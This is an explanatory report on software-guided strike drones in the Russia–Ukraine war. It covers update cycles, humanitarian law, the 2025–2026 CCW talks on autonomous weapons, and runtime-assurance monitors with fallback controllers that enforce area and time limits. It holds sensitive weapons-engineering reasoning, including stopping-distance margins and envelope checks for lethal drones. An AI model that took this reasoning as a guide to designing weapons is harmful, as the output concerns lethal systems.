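# Runtime assurance and hard-coded limits as safeguards for frequently updated autonomous weapons

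## Strike drones whose software changes every few weeks, and what a hard limit is

A strike drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive charge to a target and destroys itself in the attack. Russia and Ukraine both depend on these drones, and software does part of the flying and aiming on a growing number of them. Developers replace some of that software every few weeks, too often for a full test or legal review of each new version. One proposed safeguard is the *hard limit*, a bound on a weapon's behavior that is meant to hold whatever its guidance and recognition software decides. For example, a drone may attack only inside a certain area, or only within ten minutes of starting its search, and loading new software does not change this. One way to enforce such a limit in flight is *runtime assurance*, which means checking a system while it operates and overriding it when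 it is about to break a stated safety property.

### From launch to impact

First-person-view (FPV) drones, small multirotors that a pilot steers by watching video from the onboard camera, do much of the fighting. The drone's *flight stack*, the software that stabilizes and navigates it, turns the pilot's stick movements into motor speeds. Separate software runs the radio link. Newer drones carry a second computer, often from another supplier, that analyzes the video. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes Ukrainian firms that sell recognition and guidance as a module that fits many kinds of airframe and consists of a chip with software and sometimes a camera.

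A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched one such drone fly in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot flew it by hand, picked a target on his monitor and let go of the stick when a red flash showed that the software had locked on. The drone, which carried no explosive, then steered itself to the target, an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The drone's maker, The Fourth Law, calls the guidance unit TFL-1. It takes control for roughly the last 500 meters. Dozens of Ukrainian military units use the drone.

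Software can do four jobs on a flight like this. It can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the camera picture with stored images of the terrain. It can recognize objects, usually with a neural network the maker has trained on combat footage. It can steer the drone over the last stretch, which is called terminal guidance. It can also carry out *autonomous search*, in which the weapon looks for targets and may attack one without further human approval. The TFL-1 flight did not include autonomous search, since the pilot had already chosen the car.

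Jamming is the main reason for this autonomy, because a drone that can finish an attack alone no longer needs the radio link that the enemy is trying to break. CSIS estimates that strikes succeed around 10 to 20 percent of the time without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it, and that drones lock on from an average of 1 km in combat. It drew on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who have some interest in high numbers. At about the same time, a Ukrainian manufacturer described much worse performance in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), saying that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 meters and that the drones had trouble following moving targets. Even when a human chooses the target, the drone may hit something else. The same analysis describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3,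 a Russian strike drone, locked onto an armored vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

### Who changes the software, and how fast

The best evidence concerns radio and flight software. Most drones on both sides run Betaflight on the flight controller and ELRS on the radio link. Both programs are open source, so anyone who can program may alter them. In the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, a master sergeant in the Swedish Armed Forces followed one Russian group that began by collecting donations for army units. In 2024 the group started to publish its own version of ELRS. Version 5.2 came out that August, and the tenth version almost a year later. The group also maintains its own version of Betaflight and published release 7.7 of it on 16 December 2025.

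He describes the pace as monthly or even bi-weekly. Five whole version numbers in about a year would be about one every ten weeks, so the faster figure must include smaller releases. This is one observer's account of one group, though the releases circulate openly enough for others to check the count. He also knows of at least 25 Russian builds, about four of which received regular updates during 2025.

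Ukrainian electronic warfare drove many of these changes. Ukrainian operators had learned to imitate the control signal and stop a drone's motors in the air, so the Russian group adopted a different link protocol, more frequencies and a new frequency-hopping scheme, which it says is harder to fake. The group also changed a *failsafe*, a preset reaction to a fault. A drone normally stops its motors within seconds of losing its control signal, but the modified software lengthened that delay and disabled the motor cut-off in flight. Legitimate operators then could not stop the motors of an armed drone either, and some people got hurt.

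Ukrainian developers have also adapted the same two civilian programs. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes their versions, MILELRS and MILBETA, as resisting jamming well, but does not give the time between releases.

The accounts below explain why recognition models are updated, but not how many weeks pass between one fielded model and the next. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly, and that these models need a continuous supply of new battlefield images to stay accurate. Snow can make a model less accurate if its training images included too little of it. Opponents also change how their equipment looks. After Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian aircraft, the Russians put tires and new coats of paint on their planes, according to a Russia researcher cited in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots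 don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

An *update cycle* is the time between one fielded software version and the next. There is documentary evidence of a cycle of a few weeks for Russian radio and flight software, but for recognition models it is a reasonable guess. Broader statements about speed do not fill this gap. Phachulia (2026), in *Innovation Under Fire*, writes that development cycles have shrunk from years to "weeks or even days", but she is describing defense, government and industry together. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, quotes a judgment that a Ukrainian product can go from prototype to the front within weeks, but this refers to new products, not software updates.

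The Russian group knew which of its software versions still worked best in which area, and it distributed at least some of its software through the messaging service Telegram. Two drones of the same make launched on the same morning may well run different software, which makes it even harder to predict what either will do.

### How much autonomy is in use in 2026

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as quoted by CSIS, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Ukraine has no legal definition, and Ukrainian sources often call a drone autonomous when it only navigates or homes in on a target by itself. The TFL-1, as NPR saw it fly, is not an autonomous weapon system under the American definition.

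Terminal guidance after a human has chosen the target is widely used, and nobody seriously disputes that it is. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that frontline software mostly handles terminal guidance, route correction and tracking, while people make the lethal decisions. Commercial products also fit this description. According to its maker, the module described in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* draws a rectangle around each possible target and homes in only after the operator confirms.

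The strongest case of software choosing the final target is the Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones, of a type called Molniya, had cameras but no antenna for an operator, and that the group of about six was sending no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. According to Ukrainian officials, the one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could view the stored terrain images and read in the code which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. An operator appears to have programmed the flight to the station, where the software was to pick the exact point to hit. The Insider adds that the software reportedly looked for propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around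 a building and exploded nearby without reaching one.

On balance this account is credible, but independent experts have not yet confirmed the part about the code. The missing antenna and the radio silence make it hard to see how a person could have steered the last stretch. The claim that the software itself selected the target rests on what Ukrainian experts say they read in the code, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, but the New York Times article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three.

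The scale is much less certain. The Insider calls the targeting system experimental, but three days before the strike, Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, cited Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, as saying that Russia was already using the autonomous Molniya over the city in large numbers. The Molniya was not the first Russian drone of its kind. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Arms Trends in Ukraine*, dates the first use of the V2U, a drone that can find and attack targets by itself, to February 2025, and notes that its electronics can go into other airframes. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War described what appears to be the same drone, with reported launches of 30 to 50 a day in test configurations.

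The evidence from the Ukrainian side is mostly statements. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, has said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. In France 24's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, an analyst says that the Hornet, an American-supplied drone, can choose its own target over Russian territory. The most dramatic claim comes from a manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he told New Scientist that in a 2024 trial his drones flew to the front with no video or radio connection and killed whatever they found. He says his company has not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly treats the report as unconfirmed, since a weapon's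 seller is not a reliable sole source on its performance.

Before the July strike, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that systems able to search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still very hard to make reliable at scale, and an officer said his side's models still missed tanks that pilots could see. A limit on terminal guidance therefore applies to weapons in daily use, while a limit on autonomous search applies, as far as anyone can show, only to a few Russian types, some Ukrainian trials, and drones that do not yet exist in large numbers.

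### What a test result is worth after the next update

To be 95 percent sure that a drone attacks the wrong kind of object in fewer than one flight in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 independent flights without an error. A drone that errs once in a thousand flights on average would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through that many without an error (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). At 12 minutes each, the flights would take 600 hours, more than the 504 hours in three weeks. Ten drones flying in parallel would cut this to a few days, and simulation also helps, but the flights would have to include snow, smoke and repainted vehicles, and the tester would have to start again with the next version.

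A change to the radio link may not require repeating every test, if the recognition model has stayed the same and engineers can show that the two do not affect each other. The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to contain. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout the network, so a model that has learned to recognize tanks under snow may also classify a tractor differently, even though nobody intended this. Legal reviews that rely on test results have the same weakness, because their conclusions concern the version that the testers flew.

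A test provides evidence that one version of a drone's software has a desired property, such as making no attack outside a given area. A hard limit is supposed to guarantee that property for every version anyone may load, including a faulty one. This can work only if the mechanism that enforces the limit is separate from that software and does not rely on it for information. A separate clock can end a search on time however badly the recognition model performs. A rule that only armored vehicles are legitimate targets is less reliable, because the drone usually identifies objects with the recognition model, which the updates replace.

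The two kinds of update therefore endanger different limits. New flight software can undo a limit on area or time if that limit is in the same program, much as the Russian release disabled the motor cut-off. A new recognition model does not affect the time limit, but the limit on targets may no longer hold.

Some hard limits, such as the flight time a battery allows, need no computing. Others need runtime assurance, in which a *monitor* compares the system's state with the limits and determines when to intervene. In the best-known arrangement, the simplex architecture, the monitor switches control to a simple, trusted *fallback controller*.

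Even a perfect limit restricts only what its author specified. The Zaporizhzhia drone would very probably have stayed inside a boundary drawn around the petrol station and its surroundings, and still have killed the same three people. Engineers therefore specify limits together as an *operating envelope*, the full set of conditions (area, time, speed, target class, number of engagements) within which the weapon may act.

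The *example drone* is invented to make the arithmetic easier to follow and corresponds to no real model. It costs $500, flies at 25 m/s and can search autonomously for 12 minutes, covering 18 km. It receives a software update every three weeks, or about 17 a year. Its search phase makes it more like the autonomous Molniya than the TFL-1, whose last 500 meters would take 20 seconds at 25 m/s. The three-week cycle is in line with the Russian flight software, and the same pace is assumed for the recognition model. A first operating envelope might allow the drone one attack, on an armored vehicle, inside a marked area and within 12 minutes of the start of the search.

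## What the law asks for and what a machine can check

The conditions in such an envelope for a real drone come from the law of armed conflict, national policy, and a text on autonomous weapons that governments have been negotiating in Geneva. Anyone who specifies the envelope has to say whether a machine can test these conditions. The drafters wrote these documents for commanders and ministries. A monitor can test only statements about quantities it receives, such as "the drone is inside the marked area", and much of the law doesn't concern such quantities.

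### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war and already applies to autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), it requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. The fullest treaty text on these duties is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It binds Russia and Ukraine, but the United States and Türkiye have not joined it.

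Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under the Protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An attacker may not target a soldier who has clearly shown that he wants to surrender, as long as he neither fights on nor tries to escape.

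Proportionality concerns civilians whom the attacker does not aim at but may hit. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law provides neither the units for expected harm (H) and anticipated advantage (M) nor the value of k needed to write this rule as H ≤ k·M.

An attacker must take precautions before and during an attack. These include doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing means that keep civilian harm low. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty assumes that someone is still watching and can stop the weapon.

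### Limits that the Red Cross, the Pentagon and the Geneva group have proposed

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has recommended limits on the types of target autonomous weapons may attack, on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on the situations in which armies use them, for example only where no civilians are present. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two stricter rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships.

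The second rule exists because an object's status can change between the decision and the strike. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon finds it, whereas a tank is very likely to remain a military object. A petrol station can be a military objective only through its use, for example while army trucks refuel there. The ICRC's rule would therefore have forbidden an autonomous weapon to select the station in Zaporizhzhia or anything in it.

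The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes some of these limits a design requirement. The 2023 version requires testing to show that a system completes its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the system cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. This is close to a specification for runtime assurance, since it sets both a limit and a response to reaching it. If the enemy has jammed a drone's radio link, the drone can only end the engagement. A machine can check only the parts of the commander's intention that someone has written down as coordinates and time limits.

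This version of the directive may soon be replaced. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reports that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September. A specification that cites the directive should therefore give the date of the version cited.

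The most detailed list of limits comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980 that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five measures by which states "should ensure" human judgment and control:

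- Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
- Ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention.
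- Ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.
- Limit operation to a defined perimeter and use to military objects.

The draft contains no numbers, and even a twelve-hour search over an entire province would have a duration and a geographical scope. The person writing the specification therefore still has to decide how many minutes and which square kilometers to allow. Because the fourth measure says "and/or", a state can satisfy it with a self-destruct mechanism even if jamming stops every signal from reaching the drone. The third measure would stop a drone from rewriting its limits in flight, but it would still allow an update that widened them, because a human loads the update every three weeks.

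### From the December draft to the adopted report

The list of limits predates 2025. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group's 2023 report already called for limits on target types, duration and scope. In 2026, governments argued about how firmly to tie such measures to a requirement of human control, and how much else to say.

By July 2026 the draft had four measures instead of five. The restriction to military objects had been dropped, which the ICRC said significantly undermined the text, and the separate perimeter seems to have been dropped too. The other limits were still there on 1 September. Human Rights Watch's statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged governments to keep paragraph 36, which listed restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space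 and number of engagements, along with the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

Two days later the group's Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a revision. He said he had split one measure in two so that its opening would stand alone, and had kept the rest because many delegations thought it essential. The automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) garbles the paragraph numbers, but he almost certainly meant the measure on limits. The clause on mission parameters had been the third item in earlier versions. On 4 September, in another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate called it 36(d), which fits if the measure before it had been split. On this reading, the limits on target type, time, area and engagements were still in the text, as a separate item, on the last afternoon.

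It is less certain whether the limits remained in the text after that night. According to the Washington Post, as reported by IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors on the final day and removed a provision for a human to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch adds that the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Neither account lists the limits among the deletions. The Chair presented the adopted report a week later. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that it specified how control and human judgment are exercised and contained "relevant measures in this regard".

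The limits on target type, duration, area and number of engagements therefore probably survived in some form, but the perimeter clause and the restriction to military objects probably did not. None of these accounts quotes the clause as adopted. A contract or legal review that cites it should quote the report itself, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, not a summary or an earlier draft.

For weapons that receive frequent updates, the loss of the references to predictability and reliability may matter more than the exact wording of the limits. Drafters had already deleted these terms once from the paragraph on human control, as Human Rights Watch complained in January in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The terms returned by July, in paragraph 39(c), and the Chair tried to save them on 3 September by explaining what they meant in this context. A duty to keep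 a weapon predictable and reliable would have applied to each new recognition model, whereas a time limit only requires the new model to stop searching when the time is up.

Delegates also changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The order matters because runtime assurance is a kind of control that no human exercises during the flight. Under the new wording, a government might argue that an automatic monitor supplies the control and a commander supplied the judgment before launch. Greece accepted the change, according to the United Nations record, because the text makes clear that humans exercise this control. If Greece's reading prevails, a monitor can help a commander exercise control but cannot replace the commander.

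### Why a whitelist does not change what the weapon is

Before the group adopted paragraph 25, which characterizes lethal autonomous weapon systems, the Chair recorded an understanding that the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed for. This rules out the argument, which a manufacturer might make, that a drone restricted to armored vehicles falls outside the characterization because a human chose the target when he chose the class.

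The paragraph distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a set of potential targets. The Chair explained that a specific group is one that the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they set only a category, and the system determines which objects in it to identify, select and engage, the system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. This was the Chair's account of how the group had proceeded, and the transcript is not an official record. However, the December draft had a similar rule, under which a human setting the parameters of the target was not enough to exclude a weapon from the characterization.

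The example drone is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon system on every flight in which it searches for armored vehicles. The TFL-1 is not, because its pilot picked the car. The July strike in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify because the Chair's statement does not settle whether the target was the petrol station or the propane tank. If an operator sent the drones to one particular station, Russia could say that personnel had determined the specific target. But if the software then looked for propane tanks and chose among them, it was selecting objects from a category, and the Chair's explanation suggests that the drones were lethal autonomous weapon systems.

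Under the capability test, a drone may become an autonomous weapon through a software update that adds autonomous search to a guidance module that previously only homed in on a target the pilot had chosen. Its airframe, camera and name could all stay the same. A government that keeps a list of its autonomous weapons would have to revise the list as the software changes.

### What the November 2026 conference decided

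The group's report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday the 21st. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reported that supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate one within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed this, but the proposal failed. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The word was a compromise, because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Anews reports that the expert group may recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

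Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The CCW decides by consensus among its 128 parties, so the majority could not prevail. Russia holds that existing humanitarian law applies fully and that each state should decide for itself on the forms and methods of human control. It also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. In 2025, the United States called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a new term that humanitarian law does not require, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It asked the CCW group to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures that help to implement them. Limits on time and area would fit that request well, so American opposition to a treaty does not imply opposition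 to hard limits.

Костенко, relaying The Guardian, reports that South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement. Ukraine and China were among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans sought a consensus statement. The diplomats were unnamed and were describing an opponent, but Reuters also reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

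No CCW instrument will limit the area or duration of an autonomous search until 2028 at the earliest. Armies will adopt such limits as policy or write them into contracts, and the three duties of humanitarian law will bind armies either way.

### Which demands the drone can test

Suppose the monitor on the example drone receives the drone's position *p*, the time *t* since the search began, the number *n* of attacks already made, and the recognition model's label *c* for the object ahead. The envelope then becomes a condition that a simple program can evaluate many times a second. The drone may attack only if *p* lies in the marked area, *t* is at most 720 seconds, *n* is zero and *c* is "armored vehicle". The monitor can also read the *arming state*, which shows whether the charge is ready to explode, and check that the charge is never armed when any of these conditions fails.

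| Demand | What the monitor compares | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area or perimeter | Position with a stored boundary | Who else is inside the boundary |
| Duration | Elapsed time with a stored maximum | What has changed on the ground since launch |
| Number of engagements | This drone's attacks with a stored maximum | How many other drones are attacking |
| Deactivation | Arming state with the state the limits require | Whether the switch has really made the charge safe |
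| Type of target | The model's label with the whitelist | Whether the label is right |
| Civilian status, surrender | Nothing | The whole question |
| Expected harm against military advantage | Nothing | The whole question |

Position, elapsed time, attack count and arming state describe the drone itself, so it can measure them without interpreting the scene below. These measurements can still be wrong, for instance when jamming corrupts the position, but engineers can investigate such errors without deciding who counts as a civilian. Target type is a weaker check because it depends on the recognition model's label.

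A limit on the number of engagements adds little for a strike drone that destroys itself in the attack, because it can attack only once anyway. The Geneva drafters wanted to limit the scale of an operation, and six drones like those in the Zaporizhzhia group can make six attacks while each obeys a limit of one. Without a working radio link, a monitor on one drone cannot count the others, so the officer who decides how many drones to launch should set the limit on scale.

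The last two rows are empty because they depend on facts about other people. Civilian status depends on who someone is and what they are doing. Surrender depends on whether someone intends to surrender and has made that clear. Military advantage depends partly on plans that exist only at headquarters, so even a perfect camera could not show it.

### A tank that satisfies every limit

Seven minutes into its search, the example drone finds a tank 400 meters inside the boundary, and the recognition model correctly labels it an armored vehicle. The monitor checks that the search time of 420 seconds is below the 720-second limit, the position is inside the area, the label is on the whitelist, and the attack count is zero. All four checks pass, so the monitor allows the attack.

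Now suppose the crew has stopped the tank and is standing in the open hatches with raised hands. All four values stay the same. The tank is still a military objective, and destroying it could be lawful if the crew had walked well away from it. But with the crew in the hatches, the drone would kill men who have surrendered, and no one who saw them could lawfully order the attack. The ICRC gives this kind of case as a reason for banning autonomous weapons that target people, since it doubts that such weapons could spare wounded or surrendering combatants in realistic combat. Limiting the whitelist to vehicles does not remove the problem, because their crews can also be wounded or surrender.

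Or suppose the crew is still fighting, but the tank has pulled up beside forty people queuing for water. The four values are again the same. The tank and its crew are lawful targets, and the question is whether the expected harm to the people in the queue would be excessive. This depends on the size of the charge, how close the people are to the tank, and what the tank is about to do. A commander might accept some risk to them to stop a tank that is firing into a town, but none to destroy one that has broken down.

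Any monitor has this weakness, because it produces the same output whenever it receives the same input. The tank with a fighting crew on an empty road, the tank with a surrendering crew and the tank beside the queue all produce the same *p*, *t*, *n* and *c*. A monitor therefore cannot allow the first attack, which may be lawful, without also allowing the other two. Tighter limits on these four variables can make such situations rarer, but cannot distinguish the three cases.

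An engineer could give the monitor another input, such as a detector that cancels the attack whenever the camera shows a person near the target. That could save the people in the queue, and probably the crew in the hatches. The rule would be stricter than the law because it would also protect soldiers who are still fighting, and some armies would reject it for that reason. The detector would also miss people under a roof or inside a nearby car. It is worth having, but it would rely on a recognition model, and it would be a hard limit only if that model stayed fixed while the rest of the software changed.

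### How far a commander can judge in advance

The usual reply is that nobody expects the drone to apply the law. A commander does that before launch, and the limits keep the drone within the conditions he has assessed. The December draft makes the same link between limits and human judgment, presenting limits on targets, duration and area as a means of ensuring that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects. Artillery offers a precedent, since an officer decides before the shell lands and the law has never required him to judge again at impact.

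Israel made a related argument during the talks. According to the United Nations record, its delegate said that where personnel have determined the specific target, the human "critical targeting judgment has already been made". He therefore wanted to delete a reference to the moment of engagement. This argument is persuasive for a drone that homes in on a car its pilot has picked. It is harder to apply to the example drone, whose commander has approved armored vehicles in general and may not have seen any of them. Anews notes that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. The artillery officer, by contrast, knows where he has aimed and roughly when the shell will arrive.

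How much the commander can know in advance depends on how far people and vehicles can move while the drone searches. Suppose he has checked a marked area of 2 by 2 kilometers on live video and found no civilians. During a 12-minute search, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 1 km. To be sure that nobody walks in before the search ends, the commander must also have checked a belt 1 km wide around the area, which raises the ground he has to observe from 4 to about 15 square kilometers. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 km in that time, so ruling out cars would mean observing nearly 400 square kilometers. If the search lasted only one minute, the belt for cars would shrink to about 830 meters and the total to about 13 square kilometers. If the video is already ten minutes old when a 12-minute search starts, people on foot have 22 minutes to move, and the belt for them grows to about 1.8 km.

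These figures assume that nobody was indoors when the commander looked and that roads lead in from every direction. Real terrain may be less demanding, since a river, a minefield or a long-evacuated front line can replace the belt. The reply is strong in such places. A commander who sends the drone against tanks for a few minutes over an evacuated strip has made most of the judgment the law requires. He has not done so if he sends it over an inhabited city, even if the boundary and time limit work perfectly, because civilians are already inside the area and may be next to anything the drone selects.

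Shortening the search helps much less with surrender, because a tank's crew is already inside the boundary and needs only a few seconds to raise its hands. A crew is less likely to surrender during a one-minute search than during a twelve-minute one, but the commander cannot predict which crew will do so.

The duty to cancel an attack also remains. Suppose a second drone, on reconnaissance, shows a line of refugees entering the area in the third minute of the search. The commander can call off the attack if the link is working, but otherwise he can only wait, for up to nine minutes, and hope that the attacking drone finds nothing near the road. The time limit eventually ends this danger but does not reduce it before then, so a commander who expects to lose the link has to count all the remaining search time as time in which he cannot correct a mistake.

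His advance judgment also includes an estimate of what the drone will attack inside the boundary, and he may have based that estimate on flights with last month's recognition model. Unless someone has tested the model version he is about to launch, he should draw the boundary as if the drone might attack any vehicle inside it.

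## A monitor with a fallback controller: the simplex architecture

That boundary protects people outside it only if the drone stays inside, whichever software version it is running. The simplex architecture is meant to ensure this, and its inventors had software updates in mind. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the term to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control systems safely while they run. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the architecture as the layer that keeps vehicles and drones safe in operation when they rely on large AI models.

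### Four parts and a switching rule

The first part is the unverified controller, which is whatever software normally flies the vehicle. On a strike drone, this includes the guidance and recognition software that each update replaces. The controller proposes a command many times a second. The monitor receives the command along with the vehicle's state (position, speed, heading and so on) and predicts the command's effect. A switch then passes on either the proposed command or one from the fallback controller, which may simply brake and hover.

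The monitor must act before the vehicle reaches a limit, because vehicles take time to stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

The monitor therefore works with two sets of states. The *safe set* contains every state that obeys the limits at this moment. The *recoverable set* is the part of the safe set from which the fallback controller can keep the vehicle within the limits from then on. The car is in the safe set but not in the recoverable set. (Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the constraint set and the smaller one the safe set, so readers of their tutorial need to translate.)

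Suppose the example drone is a multirotor that can brake at a = 5 m/s² and then hover, and that it is flying straight at the boundary of its area. Let d be its distance from the boundary and v its speed. Any state with d ≥ 0 is safe. Braking to a stop takes v²/(2a) meters, so a state is recoverable if

v² ≤ 2ad

At 25 m/s, the drone has to be at least 62.5 meters from the boundary.

The switch passes on a proposed command only if it would leave the drone in a recoverable state at the next check. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. With ten checks a second, the drone covers 2.5 meters between checks. At 66 meters from the boundary, the monitor allows it to fly on, because at 63.5 meters it could still stop in time. At 63.5 meters, flying on would bring it to 61 meters, too close to stop in time, so the fallback controller brakes immediately and the drone stops 1 meter inside the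 boundary.

Designers also have to decide when the unverified controller gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched one waits for a separate condition, such as a human's approval. If a faulty update keeps steering the drone toward the boundary, an unlatched monitor will stop it there repeatedly until the battery runs out.

### Why the unverified controller's output does not matter

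We can prove by induction that a drone that starts in a recoverable state stays safe. If the monitor accepts the first command, the next state is recoverable, because the monitor checked that it would be. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback controller acts instead, and the next state is again recoverable, because a controller that can keep the drone safe from now on can still do so one step later. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the drone is always in a recoverable state and therefore safe, since all recoverable states are safe.

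This argument holds however the unverified controller chose its command, whether it is well-tested software, a neural network retrained last night, or a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when this controller changes. For the example drone, one proof would cover all 17 updates a year. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance does not replace some confidence in the controller itself.

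### What has to be true for the proof to hold

The monitor needs an accurate estimate of the drone's state. If jamming shifts the position estimate by 100 meters, the monitor will calculate the correct braking distance but apply it from the wrong position. The problem is worse for a monitor that relies on camera images because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, perception errors carry over into the descriptions of the world that later checks use.

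The monitor and switch must also act within a known time. A vehicle moving at 25 m/s travels 25 meters during a one-second delay, and the rule has to allow for the longest possible delay, not the average. Hobbs and colleagues also note that testing a predicted path only at separate points does not strictly prove that the path stays within the limits between those points.

The proof also relies on a model of how the vehicle moves. If a crew fits a heavier charge and the drone can then brake at only 4 m/s², its stopping distance grows from 62.5 to 78 meters. A drone that starts to brake 63.5 meters from the fence would then stop nearly 15 meters outside it. Wind can have the same effect. Engineers can allow for this by modeling a range of disturbances and requiring the fallback controller to succeed in all of them, but this requires a wider margin inside the fence.

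Finally, the fallback controller works only if the motors carry out its commands. It cannot brake with a broken propeller. It may also fail if its commands pass through a flight stack that the latest update has changed, so it needs the same separation as the monitor.

"From then on" has no time limit, but a hovering drone eventually runs out of battery, so the fallback controller also needs a plan that ends with a landing. Hobbs and colleagues deal with a similar problem in a spacecraft example by making the remaining fuel part of the state.

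### Thirteen lives saved by one maneuver

The strongest operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on F-16 fighters in the fall of 2014. The "unverified controller" here is a human pilot. Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the jet would take if a recovery began now. It takes over when that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain in its stored elevation data. On the F-16, the recovery is always to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5 g.

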